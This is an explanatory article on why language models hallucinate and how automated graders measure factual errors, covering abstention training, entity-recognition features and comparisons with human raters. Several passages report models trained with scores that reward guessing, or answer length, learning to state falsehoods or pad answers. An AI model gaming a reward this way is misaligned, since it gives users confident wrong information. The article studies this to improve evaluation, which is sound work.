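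The researchers changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, to "I don't know". A model trained on this data declined to answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned to random questions, and how often it declined did not depend on familiarity. The number of these answers therefore mattered less than whether they were paired with questions the model couldn't answer.

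The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. Two models each earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 for the first model and 0 for the second. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. This is direct evidence for the scoring argument, although the score here was a training reward rather than a test result.

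Reward models, which predict how good an answer is and are used to train other models, behaved similarly. If all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were correct, they increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. Such a reward model could then train another model to state falsehoods.

Gekhman and colleagues also relabeled unknown facts as "I don't know" in the training set where half the facts were unknown. At its peak, the model then declined 41% of test questions and got 62% of the rest right, and further training no longer lowered that accuracy. Both explanations fit this result, because the relabeled examples neither encourage guessing nor add new facts that could interfere with old ones.

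### A default of declining, and how a familiar name overrides it

A model can decline the right questions only if it has an internal mechanism for distinguishing which ones it can answer correctly. Developers do not program this mechanism. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies during training, and even their developers find these hard to interpret.

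In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.1 8B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break such a list into a small number of patterns, called features, which often have a recognizable meaning. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

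One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. The second also responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". Both features showed this pattern across all four kinds of entity.

To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers changed them while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question, and could even make it decline one about a famous player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The researchers had already found both features in the base model, so chat training seems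 to have put an existing signal to a new use.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Normally, parts of its later layers attend to the name and copy facts from it to the place where the answer begins. The "unknown" feature reduces that attention, even for a known name. These effects were generally weaker in the two larger models, and it is uncertain how far they apply to today's much larger ones.

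At Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They used circuit tracing, which follows how features strengthen or suppress one another on the way to an answer. It suggests the following sequence:

1. When a question comes in, a group of features that lead to "I don't know" is active by default.
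2. If the model recognizes the person or thing in question, "known entity" features become active.
3. These features suppress the default, which allows the model to answer.
4. If the model also has the fact, it gives the right answer. If it recognizes the name but lacks the fact, the default is off anyway and the model may give a plausible falsehood.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls the failure in the last step a misfire. As VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* points out, this would explain why a model may give false information about a well-known person but decline to answer about an obscure one. It might also explain the wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, though this is a guess, since the researchers traced a different model. Kalai's name appears on many papers, so a model may well recognize it, but the dissertation's title probably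 appears far less often.

Factors other than familiarity with a name also influence the default. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that role-playing as a child strengthened Claude's "I don't know" features, even on a question it normally answers correctly. A feature for problems that can't easily be solved also affected the model's signal for an unknown answer. Tracing a circuit shows that a model can go wrong in this way, but it doesn't measure what share of the model's false answers have this cause.

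The findings on known and unknown names are compatible with the theorems. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday can still abstain if it can detect that the person is unfamiliar, and these experiments suggest that even small models can often do this. But a model may recognize a person without having learned their birthday, so it needs a signal about the fact as well as the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a weaker signal about facts in a 2-billion-parameter chat model. Given one right and one wrong answer, the signal identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

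### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers train models to reason through mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct final answers. If the scoring argument is right, a reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" should discourage models from abstaining.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) applied reinforcement finetuning to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they couldn't answer. They then tested the models on questions that can't be answered, such as word problems with a missing number or "where are all aliens located?" The share of these questions that the models declined to answer fell in every case. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 30% to 8% on one set of word problems.

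When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the same model declined 85% of that set. This is good evidence that the reward caused the loss of abstention, although the smallest model hardly changed. However, only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format counted as declining, so a reply that the problem lacked information would not have counted. An unanswerable question also differs from one whose answer the model does not know. The retrained model declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so it may also decline factual questions it could answer.

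Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more overall. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 tests of o3 and o4-mini as evidence that they do. But comparisons between model generations don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in many other ways. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini both reason before answering, but gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA.

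Controlled experiments give mixed results. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) had small reasoning models answer questions from a supplied passage. Rewarding only final answers raised the share of answers supported by the passage from 66% to 77% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy score fell from 45 to 39. The researchers also report that this kind of reward worsened hallucinations in the written reasoning, which were already common before training. On one set of news articles, the passage supported 67% of the untrained model's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning traces contained no unsupported sentence. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer. When the researchers looked only at the steps that mattered most, 39% of traces had no unsupported step.

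Long reasoning can also produce errors about facts a model knows. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When an answer was wrong, a larger model found the faulty step and, if the fault was factual, turned it into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model answered that question correctly. Missing knowledge caused very few of the errors in the version trained for long reasoning. The singleton bound doesn't cover these errors either.

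In the same study, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3 base model's scores on three hallucination tests by 0.7 to 3.1 points. This is compatible with the findings of Shi and colleagues, because training can improve a model's answers to answerable questions while making it less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind, and the model never declines an answerable one. If training raises its correct answers from 60 to 70 and cuts the share of unanswerable questions it declines from 30% to 8%, its wrong answers rise from 110 to 122. If the test has only 20 unanswerable questions, wrong answers fall from 54 to about 48.

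## How an automated grader checks an answer against the web

To find out whether a change in training made a model more truthful, developers have to check the facts in many long answers. People can do this, but it is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short biographies written by language models. Each biography cost about $4 to check and contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model. Developers now leave most of this work to automated graders, many of which search the web.

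### One biography, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model who Etelka Morvay was. She is an invented botanist, and the model answers:

> Etelka Morvay was a Hungarian botanist who specialized in mosses. She was born in Szeged in 1893 and studied in Budapest. In 1921 she moved to Vienna, which lies on the Danube, and worked at its botanical garden until 1938. As a child she pressed flowers in her grandmother's Bible.

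Suppose also that she was really born in 1889, that no web page mentions the Bible, and that the web confirms everything else. A typical grader then works as follows:

1. **Extract the claims.** The grader splits the answer into single facts. The first sentence contains three (she was Hungarian, she was a botanist, she specialized in mosses) and the whole answer contains 11.
2. **Make each claim self-contained.** "She was born in 1893" becomes "Etelka Morvay was born in 1893", because a search for "she" would find nothing useful.
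3. **Drop irrelevant claims.** Vienna does lie on the Danube, but that has no bearing on who Morvay was. Ten claims remain.
4. **Search.** The grader looks for evidence on each claim, for example with the query "Etelka Morvay botanist born".
5. **Judge.** The grader compares each claim with what it found. Eight claims are true. An obituary gives 1889 as the year of birth, so 1893 is false. Nothing confirms or contradicts the story about the Bible, so the grader is unsure.
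6. **Add up.** One claim in ten is false, which gives a claim-level error rate of 10% if the unsure claim doesn't count as an error.

The first step, splitting the answer into claims, affects the error rate. A grader that kept "born in Szeged in 1893" as one claim would count nine claims, one of them false, for an error rate of 11%. The correct birthplace would get no credit because the year is wrong.

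### From Wikipedia to web search

FActScore was an early version of this procedure. The score is the share of an answer's facts that a chosen source supports, averaged over the prompts the model did not decline to answer. Min and colleagues counted facts instead of whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

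The automated grader retrieves relevant passages from Wikipedia and gives them to a language model, followed by the fact and the question "True or False?" If the model's probabilities are available, the grader takes whichever of the two words has the higher probability. Otherwise, it looks for the word in the model's reply.

Wikipedia articles leave a lot out. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but the Wikipedia article on Flaherty doesn't include it, so FActScore counts it as unsupported.

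SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which a team mostly from Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, searches Google instead. It also added steps 2 and 3. FActScore mostly didn't need step 2 because it compared every fact with the article on the person in question, whereas a web search query has to include the person's name. SAFE is slow because it searches five times for each claim. Zhao and colleagues measured 29 minutes and $0.49 per answer when the steps ran one after another. Their own grader checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, which cut the time to 7 minutes and the cost to $0.07.

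The same team released LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Some are about a particular thing, such as a person or place, and others are about a broad concept. Testers often also instruct the model to give as many details and examples as possible, as *FactAlign* (2024) did, so that the grader has plenty to check.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that SAFE tries to check everything. The claims it extracted included an opinion ("I am 1000% better") and a triviality ("3.2 is a number"). It also counted one statement about Longwood House four times by splitting it into separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. SAFE's relevance check also discarded some relevant claims.

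VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details a reader needs to identify it. This excludes opinions, advice and fiction. The extractor reads each sentence together with the question and a few neighboring sentences, so it can replace pronouns without a separate step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query. The judging model receives the titles, links and short excerpts of up to ten results, but not the full pages.

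Some claims, however, are hard to split without losing part of their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example that winning a 1968 championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A grader could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing that the victory solidified the reputation. If it checks the claim whole, it may find no page that connects the two. VeriScore is still used despite this problem, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) ran it with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

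### OpenAI's grader for GPT-5

OpenAI published the full prompts for a grader of this kind in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. OpenAI took the questions from LongFact and FActScore but replaced their graders with its own reasoning model, o3, which grades each answer in two steps.

In the first step, o3 reads the question and the answer and lists the factual claims. OpenAI instructs it to do the following:

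- List only claims about the real world, and skip anything in a story or poem.
- Write each claim as one self-contained sentence, with names in place of pronouns.
- Keep only relevant claims, meaning those whose subject appears in the question or is related to something in it.
- List a repeated claim once, and keep the claims in their original order so that related ones stay together.

The prompt includes a worked example in which two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, and a warning that a real answer may contain up to 100. The word "related" is vague, so although o3 should drop the remark about the Danube, it might keep it because Vienna is related to Morvay. That would bring the total to 11 claims and lower the error rate from 10% to 9%.

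In the second step, OpenAI's software divides the list into groups of ten and sends each group to a separate instance of o3, along with the question and the full answer. Morvay's ten claims fit in one group. Each instance can browse the web and must search at least once, with a limit of three searches per claim. It can use one source for several claims. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, using "unsure" when the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive. With each verdict, it returns its reasoning, web addresses, excerpts and a note on how each excerpt bears on the claim, so a person who doubts the verdict on Morvay's birth year can check the obituary.

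The checker sees the full answer because the first step can make mistakes. Suppose o3 had shortened the third sentence to "Etelka Morvay worked in Vienna until 1938", and the web shows that she left the botanical garden that year but taught at a Viennese school until 1945. The shortened claim is false, although the original sentence is true. Under OpenAI's rule, evidence against a claim counts only if it also contradicts the answer, and o3 has to explain how it contradicts both when it marks a claim false. VeriScore's judge cannot catch this kind of mistake because it receives only the claim and the search results.

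OpenAI changes both prompts when the model under test had no web access. Such a model sometimes admits that it doesn't know something by writing, for example, "I'm not finding anything about her later life". The first step could turn this into "Nothing is known about Etelka Morvay's later life", which the checker would mark as false if an archive has a page on that period. OpenAI therefore tells o3 to leave out claims about what information the web contains. It also tells the checker not to count such claims as errors, even if they are false, and to watch for ones that the first step has miswritten as claims about the topic.

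This exception is reasonable, but it makes the rules slightly more lenient when browsing is off. A model without web access gets no error for wrongly saying that no reliable information about Morvay exists, while a model with web access can get one for the same claim. The prompts make no similar exception for outdated knowledge, so a model answering from memory still gets an error for a fact that has changed since its training.

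For its tests on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a different grader with web access. The system card doesn't include that grader's prompt. A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged instead of on LongFact and FActScore.

### When the grader is unsure

The story about the Bible could be a family memory from a book that nobody has put online, or the model could have made it up. Evaluators can count such a claim in several ways, and for Morvay's biography the highest resulting error rate is twice the lowest.

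| Treatment of the unsure claim | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as correct | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Leave it out | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Count it as half an error | 1.5 of 10 | 15% |
| Count it as an error | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The gap can be far larger with real answers. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. If only contradicted claims count as errors, the error rate is 2.8%. If every unsupported claim counts as an error, it is 45%. VeriScore uses the stricter rule, partly because so few claims were contradicted. The short excerpts were not the main reason for the inconclusive results. The researchers read the full pages for 15 of the inconclusive claims and could confirm only one more.

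Counting unsure claims as errors penalizes a model for stating obscure facts, but ignoring them lets it include invented details that nobody can check, such as a charming childhood anecdote. A lack of evidence also counts more strongly against some claims than others. One answer that Min and colleagues examined listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Neither her Wikipedia article nor the film's mentions the connection, which is good evidence against it, because film articles usually list their cast. A lack of evidence counts for much less when the claim is about what a botanist did with her grandmother's Bible, because few web pages would record that.

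Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, chose a compromise. Their grader has an "undecidable" label that counts half as much as "unsupported", and their hallucination score is

(unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) ÷ √(all verifiable claims)

Morvay's biography scores 1.5/√10, or 0.47. The square root keeps a long answer from diluting its errors. A biography twice as long with the same error rate would score 0.67, which is worse.

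OpenAI's prompts define "unsure", but the system card doesn't specify how unsure claims are counted in the published error rates. According to the card, OpenAI follows FActScore and LongFact in reporting errors per claim. This could mean that unsure claims count as errors, as unsupported ones do in FActScore, or only that OpenAI counts claims rather than whole answers. The difference matters little if two models make similar numbers of unsure claims, but otherwise it can reverse their ranking. Suppose one model makes 3 false and 15 unsure claims per 100, and another makes 5 of each. The first model has the lower error rate if only false claims count (3% against 5%) and the higher one if unsure claims count too (18% against 10%).

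### Rewarding answers that contain more

The combined score of precision and recall that Bang and colleagues use comes from SAFE, where its name is F1@*K*. If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *N*, and the target for recall is *K*, then

precision *P* = *S*/*N*, recall *R* = *S*/*K* (but at most 1), F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Claims marked unsure count as unsupported, and the score is zero if no claim is supported. The choice of *K* largely determines what kind of answer scores highest. The table compares Morvay's biography with a shorter version, which leaves out the birth year and the Bible, and a longer one, which adds ten claims, only seven of them supported.

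| | Supported claims | F1 with *K* = 8 | F1 with *K* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Shorter version | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Longer version | 15 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

When *K* is 8, the shorter version scores highest and the longer one scores lowest. When *K* is 32, the value Song and colleagues used for LongFact, removing every error barely raises the score, while adding ten lower-quality claims raises it by half. Training a model to raise its score at *K* = 32 would mostly teach it to write more.

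Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to the same kind of question, so a model's score depends partly on how much the other models wrote. *FactAlign* used a fixed value of 100. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors longer answers. On one set of questions that mostly need short answers, web results supported 75% of GPT-4o's claims and 73% of Claude 3 Haiku's. GPT-4o still got the lower score because its answers averaged 3.4 claims, below the *K* of 4, while Haiku's averaged 5.5.

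Counting claims also treats a claim about Morvay's profession and one about the Danube as equally informative. One alternative is to decide beforehand what a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) provides a set of reference facts for each question and measures how many of them the answer covers. It also saves the web pages used as evidence, so later tests can use the same evidence even if the pages change or disappear.

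*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a checklist of required and optional points. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points earn the remaining 0.2 only if the answer covers every required point. A checklist for Morvay might require her profession and her field, and a story about a Bible would earn nothing. Each question needs its own checklist, which two language models drafted and a third merged, so the score depends on the points those models selected.

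### Graders that do not search

Tests with short answers, such as SimpleQA, avoid most of these steps. Suppose the question is "In what year was Etelka Morvay born?" and the stored answer is 1889. The grader receives the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches the stored answer. It can mark "1893" incorrect without a search. This works because Wei and colleagues chose questions with a single, indisputable answer. The result doesn't measure whether the model would get the rest of a biography right.

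The grader still has to decide what counts as a match. The SimpleQA prompt, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces in part, uses examples to show how to grade many cases. In one example, 115k and 124k are correct but 113k is not. In another, either the number or the title of a television episode is correct.

Small differences in such rules can change the results. When the grader in that study failed to return a usable label, the researchers counted the question as not attempted, which could hide a wrong answer. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter prompt that tells the grader to label an incomplete answer incorrect, but to label an answer not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim. A reply that Morvay was born "in the 1880s" might get either label. The grader must also mark a reply incorrect if it adds a false claim, but it can check the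 addition only against the stored answer and its own memory.

Other graders check an answer only against a document that the user or tester supplied. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) counts a response as inaccurate if the document contradicts it or doesn't support it. The story about the Bible would be an error unless the document contained it. This strict rule makes more sense here than on the web, because the model's task was to stay within the document. Some graders still record the two failures separately. ANAH 2.0, which Bang and colleagues describe, labels each faulty sentence either contradictory or unverifiable.

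If the supplied document wrongly gave Morvay's birth year as 1893, a grader that checks answers against that document would mark the correct answer, 1889, as wrong. OpenAI's web grader should mark 1889 as correct if its searches find the obituary and not the faulty document.

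## Studies comparing automated graders with human raters

Automated graders make mistakes, so developers compare some of their verdicts with people's. For GPT-5, OpenAI did this with the grader it used on answers to typical ChatGPT questions. People independently judged claims the grader had taken from those answers and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in using it.

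The 75% applies only to that grader. The system card reports no such check for the o3 grader that OpenAI used on the LongFact and FActScore questions. People also judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the check did not measure how often the grader failed to extract a false claim.

The card doesn't state how many claims people checked, who they were or what they could look up. It also omits how many claims the people and the grader each marked false, which readers need to judge whether 75% is a good result.

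### Why 75% agreement can be good or bad

When most claims are true, two raters will often agree even if neither can recognize a false one. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. The table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 claims and 75% agreement.

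| | Few claims marked false | Half marked false |
|---|---|---|
| People mark false | 100 | 500 |
| Grader marks false | 200 | 500 |
| Both mark false | 25 | 375 |
| Agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Chance agreement | 74% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.50 |

In the first case, people mark 90% of claims true and the grader marks 80% true. If the grader chose which claims to mark true at random, it and the people would both mark 72% of claims true (0.9 × 0.8) and 2% false (0.1 × 0.2), so they would agree on 74%. The grader flags 25% of the claims that people consider false and 19% of those they consider true, so a flag is weak evidence that a claim is false. A grader that marked every claim true would agree with people 90% of the time. In the second case, the grader flags 75% of the claims that people consider false and 25% of the others, so its flags are far more useful.

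The system card doesn't show which case is closer to OpenAI's. Most claims in ChatGPT's answers are probably true, which would make chance agreement high, but OpenAI may have chosen claims for the check so that more of them were false.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a paper by Google researchers, compared several automated graders with human labels on 402 answers, each of which was supposed to rely only on a supplied document. With one prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 83.7% of answers, which is less than it would have agreed by approving every answer. It passed 98.4% of the answers that people had marked as not fully supported.

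*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer graders and 320 answers, about 79% of which human raters had approved. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the paper's published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Grader | Agreement | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every answer | 79% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
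| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 81% | 15% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 76% | 49% | 17% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 72% | 68% | 27% | 0.32 |

In the table, the detection rate is the share of faulty answers that the grader flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flagged. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often but missed 85% of the faulty answers. Google chose the two graders in the bottom rows by a score that gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. Both agreed with people less often than a grader that approved every answer would have. The choice was still sensible, but even GPT-5 missed about a third of the faulty answers and flagged more than a quarter of the good ones.

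*The FACTS Leaderboard* combines four tests, and Cheng and colleagues report how well automated grading agreed with people on two of them. One of these asks questions about images, and people checked each answer sentence by sentence and marked contradictions. The grader caught 78% of the answers with a contradiction, but in 37% of the answers it flagged, people had found none. For the test of answers from memory, the researchers instead compared one grader with a panel of three different models, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of grader, but the comparison wouldn't reveal an error that all the graders make.

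Kappa becomes unstable when nearly every item gets the same label. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes two annotators who gave almost identical high ratings to a model's legal summaries, so their kappa was not informative on its own. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports a similar problem among medical experts and fact-checkers who looked for errors in medical text. Their raw agreement was moderate to high, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was low, partly because one label was much more common than the other. The detection and false-alarm rates are easier to interpret than kappa, provided the study also reports how many false claims they are based on.

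### Checking facts in long answers

The 2023 FActScore study describes its human raters in unusual detail. Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and passed a two-hour qualification test. Three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and the freelancers checked each fact against English Wikipedia. Most biographies had only one rater, but 10% had two, who agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

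Min and colleagues found that about 70% of the disagreements concerned facts that were open to debate, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman, who once produced a music video, counts as "a producer". Only 21% came from a rater's mistake. Much of the disagreement between a grader and a person may also be over debatable facts, in which case neither is clearly wrong.

The automated version of FActScore has an error of less than 2% in a model's overall score, but its verdicts on individual facts were much less accurate. Human raters found support for 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. A grader that combined a small Llama model with a statistical check estimated 58.7%, and one that used ChatGPT itself estimated 65.1%. Yet the ChatGPT grader was better at finding unsupported facts. It scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of unsupported facts detected with the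 share of flags that were right, while the Llama grader scored 71. The Llama grader's overall estimate was closer because the facts it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected roughly canceled out, whereas the ChatGPT grader mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts.

A grader can estimate an average well enough when its errors in opposite directions cancel out, yet be too unreliable for deciding which sentence to correct. The reverse is also possible. Whether the errors cancel is partly luck, because it depends on how many false claims the tested model makes. The Llama grader's estimate was off by 0.4 percentage points for biographies written by ChatGPT but by 9.9 points for those written by Perplexity AI, which searches the web.

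SAFE, a grader that searches Google, agreed with the freelancers' existing labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Its developers then reviewed a random 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full access to the web, and sided with SAFE in 76. Some of these disagreements probably arose because the freelancers could use only Wikipedia. Min and colleagues used the whole web to recheck 30 facts about little-known people that the freelancers had marked unsupported, and found that three were true.

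Later studies of biographies have found similar agreement. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labeled 200 randomly chosen FActScore claims. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73%. The researchers concluded that the grader was about as good as a person. They may be right, but all three could be unreliable and still agree this often.

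*Truth in Contrast* (2026) also reports kappa. Two of the researchers, with web access, labeled 109 claims from eight English biographies. The grader, a version of GPT-5.6, agreed with them on 75.7% of claims, almost the same as OpenAI's figure, with a kappa of 0.53. The two researchers agreed with each other on 88.1%, with a kappa of 0.73. The grader's agreement was therefore well above chance but clearly lower than a second person's. The grader agreed with people more often on claims translated from German and Hindi biographies (86% and 83%), but each language had only 71 claims.

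These studies gave people a ready-made list of claims, but *HalluHard* (2026) also tested how well the grader extracts claims. Two annotators listed the claims in ten answers themselves, then judged whether each claim's source existed and whether its content supported the claim. The automated grader listed more claims than they did, and it agreed with them about 88% of the time on the claims that both had listed. SAFE and a grader based on OpenAI's web search agreed less with the same annotators on whether a source's content supported a claim. Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate, but more studies should use this design because it can reveal claims that a grader overlooks.

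Agreement is much higher when the task requires less looking up. In *ListQA* (2026), people and a grader used the same written criteria to decide whether each item in a model's list was correct. They agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 items, with a kappa of 0.79. In *CAAFC* (2026), three postgraduate volunteers received each claim with two pieces of evidence, chose the stronger one and used only that to decide whether the claim was true. Their majority vote agreed with the grader with a kappa of 0.95. This suggests that a grader can compare a claim with evidence well, but it doesn't show whether a grader that has to search the web would find the right evidence.

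### When the raters are experts

Freelancers and students may miss errors that a specialist would notice, so several studies from 2026 used experts, who often disagreed with one another. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts check claims in AI news reporting, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.39. The experts' written reasons showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard rather than about the facts. The most senior group of experts then decided the final labels.

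Compared with the experts' labels, the NewsBench grader was reliable when it accepted a claim but rejected too many claims that the experts considered valid. On closer inspection, about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. A strict grader will therefore have a higher measured error rate when compared with lenient experts, even if both see the same facts.

Disagreement was also common in *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), where three meteorologists labeled the same 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each report. Agreement was highest between the majority vote of three graders and the majority vote of the three experts, which suggests that some of the disagreement was individual error that voting can remove. Graders and experts rarely gave opposite verdicts, and most of their differences involved the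 neutral label. A study's agreement figure may therefore depend heavily on how it treats neutral or unsure claims.

In medicine, agreement between automated graders and human raters depends on what they are judging. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two reviewers and a grader rated 100 answers to public-health questions. The grader's kappa with the reviewers was nearly 0.6 on completeness, compared with 0.76 between the reviewers. On factual consistency it was close to zero, far below the reviewers' agreement with each other. Averaging over all the criteria would have hidden this low agreement on the criterion that matters most for hallucinations.

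The choice of grader also matters. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two automated graders judged 100 outputs about biomedical claims, including many hard cases. Agreement among the four was low, and one of the graders rarely agreed with either student. The researchers left cases unresolved where the students disagreed, because using a grader to settle them would have meant testing it against labels it had helped create.

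### How often experts are right

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires claims whose truth is already known. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built such a test for research reports written by AI. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each expert wrote six research questions in their own field, received an AI-written report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

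The researchers gave each expert about 40 claims per report, favoring claims that were central to the report or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Most of these were real sentences in which the researchers had inserted an error, for instance by reversing cause and effect. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

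Working without AI help, the experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The experts gave about 56 wrong verdicts and only 23 claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, and probably more. Wrong labels do not explain the low score, because the experts confirmed 99.3% of the labels when the researchers later showed them how the test claims were made.

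This result shouldn't be applied to simpler facts. Checking one claim in a research report can take hours and several papers, while an obituary can be enough to confirm someone's year of birth. The study also covered only 15 reports in five fields. But it used specialists who chose their own topics and had a financial reason to be careful. If they miss this many errors, an automated grader that disagrees with an expert in a difficult field may well be right.

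Huang and colleagues therefore let the experts revise their labels. An AI agent checked the same claims, and wherever its verdict differed from the current label, the expert read its reasoning and decided whether to change the label. The experts didn't know how good the agent was. In the first round, they accepted about 80% of the agent's correct proposed changes and rejected 83% of its incorrect ones. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the experts' accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%.

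The finished benchmark is a much harder test for a grader like SAFE than biographies are. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, labeled only 56% of the sentences correctly, mainly because it accepted only 41% of the supported ones. The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reached 83% with the same model and 87% with GPT-5. However, the experts had revised their labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's reasoning in the second and third rounds, so the labels may be biased in its favor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark revised this way can drift toward the tendencies of the agents involved. They use the hidden test claims, whose answers don't change, to watch for this.

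### Mistakes that people and graders share

OpenAI and the SAFE team both examined cases where the grader and people disagreed to decide which was right. This finds people's mistakes efficiently but misses every claim that both got wrong. If the freelancers and SAFE were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be about 93%, which is the 72% of claims on which they agreed plus 76% of the other 28%. But nobody checked the claims on which they agreed, so the true figure could be lower.

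Such a review can also raise the grader's measured accuracy but never lower it, because every disagreement counts as the grader's mistake beforehand and the reviewers never look at the claims where it already counts as right. Huang and colleagues reviewed disagreements in this way when they tested DeepFact-Eval on older sets of labeled claims. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the reviewers examined the 29 claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the original label differed, but not the 159 on which they matched. This raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%.

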